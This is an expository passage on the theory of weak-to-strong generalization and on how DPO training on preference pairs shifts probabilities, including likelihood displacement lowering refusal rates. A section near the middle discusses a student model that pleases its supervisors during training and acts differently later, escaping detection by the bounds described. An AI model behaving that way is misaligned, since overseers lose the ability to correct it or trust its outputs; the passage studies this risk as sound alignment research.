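The models of fine-tuning discussed so far assume that the training answers are right, apart from random noise. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model supplies the answers and makes mistakes of its own, yet the stronger model trained on them often ends up more accurate than the weaker one, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. Theorists have explained it in several ways, all of which require the stronger model to fail to learn some of the weaker model's errors.

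### The OpenAI experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a stand-in for a future problem. RLHF works when people can tell good answers from bad ones. People supervising a model far more capable than themselves could not always do this. They might, for example, have to judge whether a million lines of complicated code were safe to run. Nobody could study that situation directly in 2023, so the team used a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman model. They hoped the large model already knew how to do the task from pretraining, so that the labels only had to indicate which task was meant.

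They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned the large model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered,

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak model}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak model}}.$$

If the weak model scores 60 per cent, the ceiling is 80 and the student scores 70, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50 per cent. The models were base models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

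| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Over 20% even with very weak labellers, often over 50% for the largest students | A loss term that rewards confidence: from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest labellers, over 40% at some small gaps | A chain of models of increasing size |
| Predicting people's preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 10% | Next-token training on the answers beforehand: 10 to 20 points more |

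The last row matters most for alignment, because RLHF depends on a reward model trained on this kind of comparison. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

One objection is that the large models had probably seen similar questions, with human answers, in their pretraining text. To test this, the team used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to label photographs for image networks pretrained without labels. AlexNet was right on 56.6 per cent of the images. A classifier trained on its labels, using features from the best of these networks, reached 64.2 per cent, compared with 74.9 per cent when trained on the correct labels.

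The students agreed with the weak model more often than it was right, so they copied some of its errors. Larger students copied fewer of these errors than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to fit them.

### When disagreement measures the gain

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, the student improves on the weak model by at least as much as the two disagree. In the paper's setup, fine-tuning keeps the student's pretrained features frozen and picks the function closest to the weak labels from a class $C$. This class must be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. The linear functions of a fixed set of features form such a class.

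Write $f$ for the true function, $w$ for the weak model and $s$ for the student. Let $\langle g,h\rangle$ be the average of $g(x)h(x)$ over inputs, so that $\|g\|^2$ is the mean square of $g$. Suppose that $C$ contains $f$. Then it also contains every point $s+t(f-s)$ on the line from the student to the truth, for $t$ between 0 and 1. None of these points is closer to $w$ than $s$ is, so

$$\|s+t(f-s)-w\|^2=\|s-w\|^2+2t\,\langle f-s,\,s-w\rangle+t^2\|f-s\|^2\;\ge\;\|s-w\|^2.$$

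Subtracting $\|s-w\|^2$, dividing by $t$ and letting $t$ go to zero gives $\langle f-s,\,s-w\rangle\ge0$. The weak model's error is $\|f-w\|^2=\|f-s\|^2+\|s-w\|^2+2\langle f-s,\,s-w\rangle$, and therefore

$$\underbrace{\|s-f\|^2}_{\text{student's error}}\;\le\;\underbrace{\|w-f\|^2}_{\text{weak model's error}}-\underbrace{\|s-w\|^2}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

In a task with only two inputs, a function is a point in the plane, and we can measure error by summing squared differences instead of averaging them. If the truth is $(3,0)$, the weak labels are $(1,2)$, and the student can only produce points on the horizontal axis, then the student's closest fit to the labels is $(1,0)$. The weak model's error is 8, the disagreement between the student and the weak labels is 4, and the student's error is 4. The student keeps the horizontal part of the weak model's error but loses the vertical part,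 which it cannot represent.

A more flexible student does worse here. One that could produce any point in the plane would copy the labels and their error of 8. The truth must also lie in the student's class. If the truth is $(3,1)$, the student still ends at $(1,0)$ and still disagrees with the labels by 4, but both models now have an error of 5, so there is no gain. Charikar and colleagues allow for a truth outside the class with a correction that grows with the square root of the student's best possible error, and they add further corrections for limited data.

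In their simulations, the gain almost exactly equalled the disagreement, as the theorem implies for linear classes containing the truth, where the angle in the proof is a right angle. They also tested language-model-style networks that predict properties of molecules, using weak models of eight sizes. On a dataset of how readily molecules dissolve in fat, all eight students had errors higher than the weak error minus the disagreement (1.07 against 0.90 in one case), so the corrections were not negligible. Even so, the student with the lowest weak error minus disagreement also had the lowest error.

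A supervisor who sees only the labels and the student's answers can't tell whether the student has improved, because disagreement between them can reflect either a gain or a loss in accuracy. When Charikar and colleagues had the stronger network label data for the weaker one, the disagreement measured how much accuracy was lost. The same happened when both networks had little pretraining data, because the simpler one then learned better features.

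The original theorem covers squared error, but most of the OpenAI tasks were classification. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The original theorem also assumes that the student's model class is convex, which is usually false for neural networks. The paper therefore lets the student average the outputs of $k$ networks, which leaves an error term that vanishes as $k$ grows.

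### Stopping before the student learns the errors

A large network can represent almost any function, including the weak model's errors, so the shape of its function class can't be the whole explanation. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping training early can also let a student outperform its teacher. Both networks have two layers, and only the output weights are trained, while the hidden weights stay at their random initial values. The teacher, which is the weak model, has few neurons, and the student has very many. The teacher trains on unlimited correct data, so its errors come only from its small size.

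The student is a fixed-kernel model that starts at zero. If $\psi_i$ are the eigenvalues of its kernel and $w_i$ the components of the teacher's function along the matching eigenfunctions, the student's components at time $t$ are

$$s_i(t)=(1-e^{-\psi_i t})\,w_i.$$

A strong model trained indefinitely on a weak model's labels copies the weak model completely, including its errors. But it learns components with large eigenvalues sooner. If the true function lies mostly in those components, then for part of training the strong model has learned most of the true function but few of the weak model's errors.

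Suppose two components have eigenvalues 1 and 0.01. The true function is $(1,0)$ and the teacher's is $(0.9,0.3)$, which has an error of 0.10. At time 7 the student is at about $(0.90,0.02)$ and its error is 0.011. By time 100 its error has risen to 0.046, and it eventually approaches the teacher's 0.10.

The student's lowest error in this example is close to the square of the teacher's. The teacher is the best fit to the truth that its few neurons allow. If its error is $L$, in units where the truth has mean square 1, its component along the truth is therefore $1-L$. This component is too small by $L$, which contributes only $L^2$ to the error. The remaining $L-L^2$ lies in other directions, and a student that learns only the true direction avoids it.

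Medvedev and colleagues prove that no stopping time can bring the student's error below $\tfrac34L^2$. Training from zero multiplies each component of the labels by a factor between 0 and 1. All functions of this kind lie inside a sphere whose diameter runs from zero to the teacher's function, and the truth is at least

$$\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{1+3L}-\sqrt{1-L}\right)$$

away from that sphere. The square of this distance is never less than $\tfrac34L^2$. For $L=0.1$ it is 0.0092, slightly below the 0.011 in the example. A chain of very wide students with the same kernel can't get past the limit either, because shrinking a component twice is still shrinking it. The limit does not apply to a student that starts fine-tuning with a pretrained output layer, since its function is then more than a shrunken copy of the labels. For language models this exception is the normal case.

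Medvedev and colleagues prove that the student's error is of order $L^{1.49}$ for ReLU networks and $L^2$ for linear networks, ignoring logarithmic factors. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) obtain $L^2$ for ReLU networks too, when the inputs lie on a sphere and the target is a single spherical harmonic, the equivalent of a pure frequency. Their result relies on a Gaussian approximation that closely matches simulations but which they have not proved for these networks.

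The gain can be smaller when the target mixes frequencies. Oliveira and Paquette consider a target with a large low-frequency part and a very small high-frequency part. By the time the student has learned the small part, it has also begun to copy the teacher's high-frequency errors about the large part. In their example, the student's error is at least of order $L^{5/3}$ at every stopping time. If the teacher is too small to represent the high-frequency part, the student can improve on it only by a constant factor. The student can remove random errors that come from the teacher's particular neurons, but it can't recover the missing high-frequency part.

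Medvedev's teacher has unlimited data and no label noise. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the teacher $n$ examples with noisy labels, adds a penalty on large weights to both networks, and analyzes how fast each network's error falls as $n$ grows. If the eigenvalues decay as $1/k^2$ and the target's squared components decay as $1/k^3$, a teacher with too small a penalty can have an error proportional to $n^{-0.1}$, while a well-tuned student trained on its labels reaches $n^{-2/3}$. A thousand times more data then halves the teacher's error and divides the student's by a hundred. In extreme cases, the teacher's error does not fall with more data at all, but the student's still falls at the best possible rate.

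The student improves on the teacher only by correcting the teacher's bad tuning. A well-tuned teacher also reaches $n^{-2/3}$, and Wu and colleagues prove that no student can then improve the exponent. They also show that the student must fit fewer components than the teacher to get a better exponent. The "strong" model's advantage in this theory is therefore rather different from that of a large language model, which can draw on knowledge that a small one lacks.

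In the OpenAI experiments on language tasks, early stopping at the best moment raised the PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end. But finding that moment required the correct labels, which a real supervisor wouldn't have. Stopping when agreement with the weak labels was highest raised the PGR by only about 5 points. The same problem arises in the theory, because the best stopping time depends on the unknown target function.

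### Learning a feature the weak model cannot use

The assumption that features stay frozen during fine-tuning is a poor match for what Burns and colleagues observed, because fine-tuning on weak labels improved the model's features. A linear classifier trained on correct labels scored 72 per cent on average with the base model's features and 78 per cent with the features of the model fine-tuned on weak labels. Full fine-tuning on correct labels gave 82 per cent.

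*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes a student whose features change during training. Each input has a yes-or-no label and three patches in random order. Two patches carry signals about the label, and the third is random noise. An easy signal always points the same way for a given label, while a hard signal can appear with either sign. The weak model is linear, so it can't use the hard signals, whose positive and negative versions cancel. The student has a hidden layer of ReLU neurons and can use different neurons for the two signs.

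In the simulation, 40 per cent of the inputs have only easy signals, 30 per cent have only hard ones and 30 per cent have one of each. The weak model should be right on the 70 per cent with an easy signal and guess on the rest, which would give an accuracy of 85 per cent, and it scored 85.1 per cent.

The student learns the hard signals from inputs that contain both easy and hard signals, because the weak model labels those inputs correctly. Hard signals appear with correct labels about twice as often as with wrong ones (0.6 against 0.3 per input, counting a hard-only input twice because it has two hard patches). Training therefore pushes the student, on balance, towards using them correctly.

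The amount of weakly labelled data determines what happens next. When data are scarce, the student fits every label, including the wrong ones, by memorizing the noise patches. Oh and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on

$$\frac{n\,p_b^2\,\|\nu\|^4}{\sigma^4 d},$$

where $n$ is the number of weakly labelled examples, $p_b$ the share of inputs with both kinds of signal, $\|\nu\|$ the strength of the hard signals, $\sigma$ the strength of the noise and $d$ the dimension of a patch. If this number is above some constant, the memorized errors do almost no harm on new inputs, whose noise is different. Theorists call this benign overfitting. Below a similar constant, the student has not learned the hard signals well enough and keeps getting a fixed share of the hard-only inputs wrong. The simulation with 75 examples, where the number is 0.5, ended near the weak model's accuracy. With 2,000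 examples, where it is 13.5, the student clearly beat the weak model. Oh and colleagues cite earlier work by David Wu and Anant Sahai, who found a similar change from random guessing to success in linear classifiers that fit every weak label.

When data are abundant, the student learns the signals before it can memorize much noise. With 20,000 examples, its test accuracy came close to 100 per cent while its predictions still disagreed with the wrong labels in its training set. Further training then lowered its test accuracy. Once the student fits the correctly labelled examples well, they hardly affect the weights, while the wrongly labelled ones continue to change them. Oh and colleagues prove the early success, but they observed the later decline without proving it.

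A similar pattern appeared with modified images of handwritten digits, some dimmed to make them hard to read. The student was 1.4 points worse than the weak model when trained on 500 weakly labelled images, 2.4 points better with 1,000 and only 0.7 points better with 2,500. Results varied by up to 4 points between runs, so this rise and fall is suggestive at best.

This account comes closest to the original hope, since the student uses something that the weak model could not. But the student learns the hard signals from scratch, whereas a pretrained language model may already have them. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) includes pretraining and treats training a two-layer reward model on weak labels as eliciting features that pretraining has already produced.

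### Errors that are easy to learn

In all these models, the gain depends on errors that the student can't fit, fits too slowly to matter, or fits only by memorizing noise. The models predict little or no gain when the errors follow a simple rule. In the plane example, weak labels of $(1,0)$ lie on the student's axis, so the student copies them exactly and gains nothing. In the early-stopping example, if the erroneous component has the same eigenvalue as the true one, the student moves along a straight line from zero to the teacher's function, and its error never drops below the teacher's 0.10. If the student learns the erroneous component faster than the true one, it is worse than the teacher throughout training.

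In the feature-learning model, the weak model's labels can even harm the student. The weak model guesses on hard-only inputs, so its errors there follow no rule the student could learn. If it instead labelled all those inputs wrongly, with inputs mixed in the simulation's proportions, the hard signals would appear with wrong labels twice as often as with correct ones, and training would push the student to associate them with the wrong labels.

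Burns and colleagues tested whether a student gains less when it can easily imitate the weak model. In one experiment, the weak models were linear classifiers on a subset of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce their answers perfectly, and it hardly improved on them. When the team instead flipped correct labels at random to produce the same error rate, the student did much better than its labels. When they made imitation trivial by writing the weak model's answer into every prompt, the average PGR fell from about 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent without the confidence term, and from about 80 per cent to 5 per cent with it.

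Human errors may be more like the errors in the last experiment than like random flips. People make systematic mistakes, and a model pretrained on human writing is likely to be good at predicting what people will say. A superhuman model trained on human judgments could therefore learn to report what a human would conclude instead of what it can work out itself. Burns and colleagues list this among the main differences between their experiment and the real problem, and warn that it may have made their results look too good.

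*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also finds, in theory and in experiments with language models, that the main limits come from the weak model and the training objective. It recommends choosing a weak model that generalizes well and has well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time, and not training the strong model for too long. These precautions are sensible, but humans supervising a superhuman model might not generalize well or be well calibrated themselves.

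Charikar and colleagues suggest combining several weak models, so that the student might discard the separate flaws of each. In the plane, the labels $(1,2)$ and $(5,-2)$ each have a squared error of 8, but they average to the correct label, $(3,0)$, because their errors are opposite. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the supervisors share, and shared human errors are the ones a student would learn most easily. Oh and colleagues suggest selecting training examples that contain both easy and hard information. That could help if someone can recognize such examples without already understanding the hard part.

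### A student with aims of its own

In all the models described here, the student is a function that training moves towards the labels, and its mistakes come from its features, its data or when training stops. None of these students pursues a goal, so the models don't cover a student that understands what its supervisors want, gives the expected answers during training and acts differently later.

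The disagreement bound would not detect a student that behaves well on all inputs like those it trained on but badly on some other kind, because the bound averages errors over the training distribution. The random-feature and feature-learning results also use test inputs from that distribution. Labels can also pass on a model's hidden traits, even when the data is unrelated to those traits, and this needs a separate analysis.

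Burns and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem. They explicitly assume that base models will be highly intelligent without having long-term goals, and so will not deceive their trainers. They say researchers still have to check this assumption or make it true. They plan to elicit such a model's abilities and use them to build aligned systems, with weak-to-strong training as one of several parts of the plan.

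The assumption matters particularly for the confidence term, the paper's most successful method on language tasks. This term strengthens the student's own answer when it contradicts the label, on the expectation that the student is more likely to be right. It would also strengthen the answer of a student that contradicts the label because it has a different objective.

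## How does training on one preference pair change the other answers?

A preference pair is only a comparison between two answers to the same prompt, whereas each label in weak-to-strong training gives the student a target. Training on a pair can make both answers less likely, and it also changes the probabilities of answers that aren't in the data. Theorists can calculate these side effects for a single small training step, and for somewhat longer training if the model's internal representations stay fixed.

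### The DPO loss

Suppose people prefer the answer $y^+$ to the answer $y^-$ for a prompt $x$. DPO trains the model to lower the loss

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy being trained. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before DPO, usually taken after supervised fine-tuning. Each logarithm measures how much an answer's probability has changed relative to the reference model. The logistic function $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns the scaled difference into a probability.

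*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives this loss from RLHF, which maximizes a reward $r(x,y)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. The best policy for that objective is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. In the Bradley–Terry model of choice, people pick $y^+$ over $y^-$ with probability $\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the difference. The DPO loss is the negative log-probability of the choice people made.

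A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model. If one answer's reward exceeds the other's by 1, the best policy multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{1/\beta}$. This factor is about 2.7 for $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 for $\beta=0.1$.

The loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.1. A policy that gives them 0.4 and 0.1 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.1 and 0.025, because both policies double the ratio of the two probabilities from 2 to 4. In the second policy, both answers have lost probability, and other answers share 87.5 per cent of the total in proportions that the loss does not constrain.

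### How a step on one answer reaches another

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of a training step into three factors. A language model computes a score called a logit for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum. After a small gradient step on the input $x$ with answer $y$, the log-probabilities on another input $x'$ change by

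$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x')\approx-\eta\,A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x,y).$$

$G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on the training input. In supervised fine-tuning, it equals the current probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the correct token's entry. $K$ is the NTK, now a matrix because there are many logits, and it converts $G$ into changes in the logits on the other input. $A$ subtracts the probability-weighted average change from each logit's change, because the probabilities must still sum to 1.

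Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on both inputs, and the model trains on the first token for one input. Then $-G$ is $(0.5,-0.3,-0.2)$. If $\eta K$ halves it, the logits on the other input change by $(0.25,-0.15,-0.10)$. The probability-weighted average of these changes is 0.06, and subtracting it gives log-probability changes of about $+0.19$, $-0.21$ and $-0.16$.

For answers with many tokens, the framework treats each token as a separate prediction from the prompt and the preceding tokens. $K$ then depends on the answers as well as the prompts, so training on one answer affects other answers to the same question. DPO has two terms of this kind. One pushes the preferred answer's probability up, and the other pushes the rejected answer's probability down. Both terms shrink as the gap between the answers grows.

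Ren and Sutherland add up the effects of many training steps by assuming that the relative influence of one example on the others stays roughly stable during training, which is weaker than assuming a fixed kernel. They tested the account on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They used 5,000 preference examples from each of two datasets and tracked several kinds of answers to 500 of the prompts.

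During supervised fine-tuning, paraphrases of the training answers first became slightly more likely and then less likely, although the models never trained on them. In the framework, the rise comes from $K$, which passes part of the upward push on a training answer to similar text. This push fades as the training answer becomes likely, and the paraphrases then become less likely because probabilities must sum to 1. Scrambled versions of the training answers, for which $K$ should be small, became less likely from the start.

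As training continued, the model became increasingly likely to answer a question with the training answer to a different one. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why a fine-tuned model sometimes answers one question with facts or phrases from another.

### The squeezing effect

Every response that Ren and Sutherland tracked lost probability during DPO, including the preferred answers and their paraphrases. They trace this to the effect of softmax when training lowers the probability of an already unlikely answer.

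Suppose four possible answers have probabilities 0.80, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one, the rejected answer. A gradient step of size 1 on the logits lowers the last logit by 0.99 and raises each of the others by its own probability. The new probabilities are about 0.893, 0.055, 0.049 and 0.002. The most likely answer gains about 0.09, nearly all of it from the two middle answers, which is called the squeezing effect. If the same step pushes down the most likely answer instead, the other three all gain.

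Ren and Sutherland prove that, in a simple classifier, the rejected answer always loses probability and the most likely of the other answers always gains probability. The remaining answers tend to lose probability, and this tendency is stronger when the distribution is sharply peaked and the rejected answer is very unlikely.

To find where the probability went in real models, Ren and Sutherland tracked the most likely token at each position, given the preceding part of the preferred answer. The average log-probability of these token sequences rose from $-113$ to $-63$ over eight passes through the data. Supervised fine-tuning had raised that of the preferred answers only from $-130$ to $-90$. The most likely tokens do not necessarily form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that the effect contributes to repetitive text. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also found that probability concentrated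 on outputs to which Pythia-410M already gave high probability, while both answers in the pair became less likely.

The squeezing effect may explain why DPO often works better on answers the model has just written, since the model rarely gives these a very low probability. It also suggests a simple remedy, which is to include the rejected answers in supervised fine-tuning so that they are no longer unlikely when DPO begins. Before DPO, models trained this way were slightly worse than ordinary ones, winning 47 per cent of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO, they won 69 per cent, or 60 per cent with Claude as the judge.

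However, this is the effect of the downward push alone. If both answers are single tokens, the upward push starts from the same probabilities, and the two pushes add up to a change of $+1$ for the preferred logit, $-1$ for the rejected logit and 0 for the rest. If $K$ merely scaled this change, the preferred answer would always gain probability. In longer answers, the two answers' tokens follow different text, so the pushes don't cancel in this way, and Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect becomes more complicated.

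### When the two answers are alike

Yet Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that the preferred answer can lose probability even when both answers are single tokens. They use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the preferred answers become less likely on average even as the preference loss falls. In their simplest experiment, a model had to say in one token whether it agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned it on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

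| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained, apart from spelling variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none |

Displacement is harmless in the last row, where the probability moved to other spellings of "Yes". In the other rows, where the two tokens have similar meanings, some of the probability moved to tokens with a different or opposite meaning.

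The theory uses the hidden state $h$, the vector from which the model's last layer computes the logits. Each token $i$ has an output vector $w_i$, and its logit is $w_i\cdot h$. Razin and colleagues treat $h$ and the output vectors as if gradient flow could adjust them directly, ignoring the network that produces $h$. In terms of the three factors, the kernel between the logits of tokens $i$ and $j$ is then $w_i\cdot w_j$, plus $\|h\|^2$ if they are the same token. For one pair of single-token answers with probabilities $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$, the log-probability of the preferred token changes at a rate proportional to

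$$(w_+-\bar w)\cdot(w_+-w_-)+\|h\|^2\,(1-\pi_++\pi_-),$$

where $\bar w$ is the average of all output vectors, weighted by probability. The second term is always positive when $h$ is not zero. The first can be negative, because training moves the hidden state along $w_+-w_-$, and this direction may raise the average logit more than the preferred one.

Suppose the output vectors are single numbers: 1 for the preferred answer, 0.9 for the rejected answer and 3 for a third answer. Fixed offsets in the logits set the initial probabilities to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and $h$ starts at zero, so the second term vanishes. A unit step along the difference $1-0.9$ moves $h$ by 0.1 and raises the logits by 0.1, 0.09 and 0.3. The probability-weighted average rise is about 0.18, so the log-probabilities change by about $-0.08$, $-0.09$ and $+0.12$. The step widens the log-probability gap between the preferred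 and rejected answers, as the loss requires, but it also lowers the preferred answer's probability from 40 to 37 per cent and raises the third answer's from 40 to 45 per cent.

If these numbers measured agreement with a statement, the three answers could be "No", "Never" and "Yes". "No" is slightly milder than "Never", so a step from "Never" towards "No" is also a step towards "Yes". Razin and colleagues give a similar explanation for real models, whose output vectors partly encode meaning. Subtracting two similar vectors removes most of what they share, and the remainder can point towards an unrelated or opposite token.

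Longer answers also depend on the hidden states at each position. Let $H_+$ be the sum of the hidden states over the tokens of the preferred answer, and $H_-$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Razin and colleagues derive a score for the similarity of the pair,

$$\text{CHES}=H_+\cdot H_--\|H_+\|^2,$$

short for centered hidden embedding similarity. Their analysis predicts that pairs with higher scores cause more displacement. To get this simple form, they set a set of varying coefficients to 1, having found that in practice most of them are positive.

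They tested the prediction by ranking the pairs in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, by score and training models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Preferred answers gained log-probability in the lowest-scoring groups, but as the score rose, the gains always shrank and then turned into growing losses. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

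The score also depends on length. Hidden states in these models nearly always have positive inner products with one another, so a longer rejected answer makes $H_+\cdot H_-$ larger. If $H_+$ is $(2,0)$ and $H_-$ is $(1,1)$, the score is $-2$. A rejected answer three times as long might triple $H_-$, which would raise the score to 2.

### Fewer refusals after training to refuse

Displacement can defeat the purpose of safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more using DPO. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and a separate model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over non-refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred answer when both had the same label.

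The refusal rate on training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on test prompts. The training aimed only at refusal, so a deliberate trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

In more than 70 per cent of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Training to make one refusal less likely and a very similar one more likely shifted probability from refusals to harmful answers. Razin and colleagues found the same effect when they trained separately on pairs of harmful answers.

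Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest scores, after correcting for length, raised the refusal rate. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. Filtering wastes most of the data, however, because refusals fell again when more than 15 per cent of the pairs were kept. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical problem for DPO and similar methods, and proposes using ambiguous pairs as comparison signals instead of training on them directly.

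Razin and colleagues don't claim that displacement always does harm. DPO has often improved general instruction following, where probability may move to answers that are just as good. Their theory also generally can't predict whether the answers that gain probability will be good or bad.

### The balance between the two pushes

The condition for displacement has a simple exact form that doesn't require treating hidden states as free parameters. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, write $s_+$ and $s_-$ for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities with respect to the weights. If the loss pushes the preferred answer up with strength $d_+$ and the rejected one down with strength $d_-$, gradient flow on that pair gives

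$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y^+\mid x)=d_+\|s_+\|^2-d_-\,s_+\cdot s_-,$$
$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y^-\mid x)=d_+\,s_+\cdot s_--d_-\|s_-\|^2.$$

In DPO the two strengths are equal, so the preferred answer loses probability exactly when $s_+\cdot s_-$ exceeds $\|s_+\|^2$. The CHES score makes the same comparison using summed hidden states instead of gradients.

Take gradients $s_+=(1,0)$ for the preferred answer and $s_-=(1.5,1)$ for the rejected one. With strengths $d_+=d_-=1$, their log-probabilities change at rates of $-0.5$ and $-1.75$, so both answers become less likely while the gap between them grows. Raising $d_+$ to 2 changes the rates to $+0.5$ and $-0.25$, so the preferred answer rises and the rejected one falls, as a developer would want. Raising $d_+$ to 3 makes both rise. The developer gets the desired result only if $d_+/d_-$ is between 1.5 and about 2.17, and this range narrows as the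 two gradients become more similar in direction.

Chen and colleagues built a correction that keeps the ratio near the middle of this range by measuring the gradients of the output layer during training. The correction seems to help mainly when training would otherwise go wrong. On Mistral-7B, where the uncorrected DPO run failed badly, it raised DPO's average score on six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. SimPO, a variant of DPO, reached 36.4 with or without the correction. On Qwen2.5-7B, the correction raised DPO's average by only half a point.

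Other recent work also attributes the problem to the strength of the downward push. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, finds that squeezing occurs when the rejected answer is already easy to tell apart from the preferred one. The loss on such a pair is small, but the downward push can remain large. *AdaDPO* (2026) describes a separate imbalance in how the loss depends on the probabilities themselves. If the preferred answer has probability 0.10 and the rejected answer 0.02, and the reference model gives both the same probability, the loss is five times as sensitive to the rejected answer's probability as to the preferred answer's.

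*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) instead changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. It proves a condition that the penalty must meet to avoid displacement, though meeting it may not be enough. The result applies to the optimal policy and does not describe how the policy changes during training.

### From one step to a full run

A full DPO run becomes tractable if the hidden states are frozen and only the output layer trains. Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, follow the reward margin $r_j$ of each pair $j$, which is the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. Let $h_j$ be the hidden state for prompt $j$. Let $u_j$ be a vector with $+1$ for the preferred token, $-1$ for the rejected one and 0 elsewhere. For single-token answers and $N$ training pairs,

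$$\frac{dr_j}{dt}=\frac{\beta^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma(-r_i)\,(u_i\cdot u_j)\,(h_i\cdot h_j).$$

Only the margins change in this equation, so it describes the entire training run. Each pair's influence is a fixed term multiplied by $\sigma(-r_i)$, which shrinks as the model learns that pair.

Suppose two prompts have hidden states of length 1 with an inner product of 0.5. If "Yes" is preferred to "No" for both, the first prompt's margin initially grows at a rate of $0.75\beta^2$. If the second prompt has the opposite preference, the rate is only $0.25\beta^2$.

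Im and Li use this equation to study training on $K$ different values, such as risk aversion or open-mindedness. For each value, one cluster of statements expresses it and another contradicts it. The hidden states of all clusters share a common component, and the remaining directions are perpendicular for different values. With $Q$ examples per cluster and training stopped early, they prove that the share of new examples with a margin of zero or below is, with high probability, at most

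$$2KQ^2e^{-Q/45}.$$

For ten values, this bound falls below 5 per cent at about 880 examples per cluster. For a hundred values, that takes about 995 examples per cluster, so the data needed per value grow only logarithmically with the number of values. But the theorem guarantees nothing at these sizes, because its bound on the probability that its conclusion fails is above 1. For ten values, that bound stays above 1 until each cluster has about 160,000 examples.

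The qualitative predictions match experiments better. When Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements from 1 to 16 personas, margins grew more slowly with more personas, even when they trained all layers. In three models, the test error grew almost linearly with the number of personas, which is consistent with the bound.

A positive margin means only that the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's is higher than it was under the reference model. The rejected answer may still be more likely. In the theorem, no training margin exceeds $\log 3$ at the stopping time, so training can't reverse the ranking if the rejected answer is more than $3^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the preferred one under the reference model. That threshold is 3 for $\beta=1$ and 59,049 for $\beta=0.1$.

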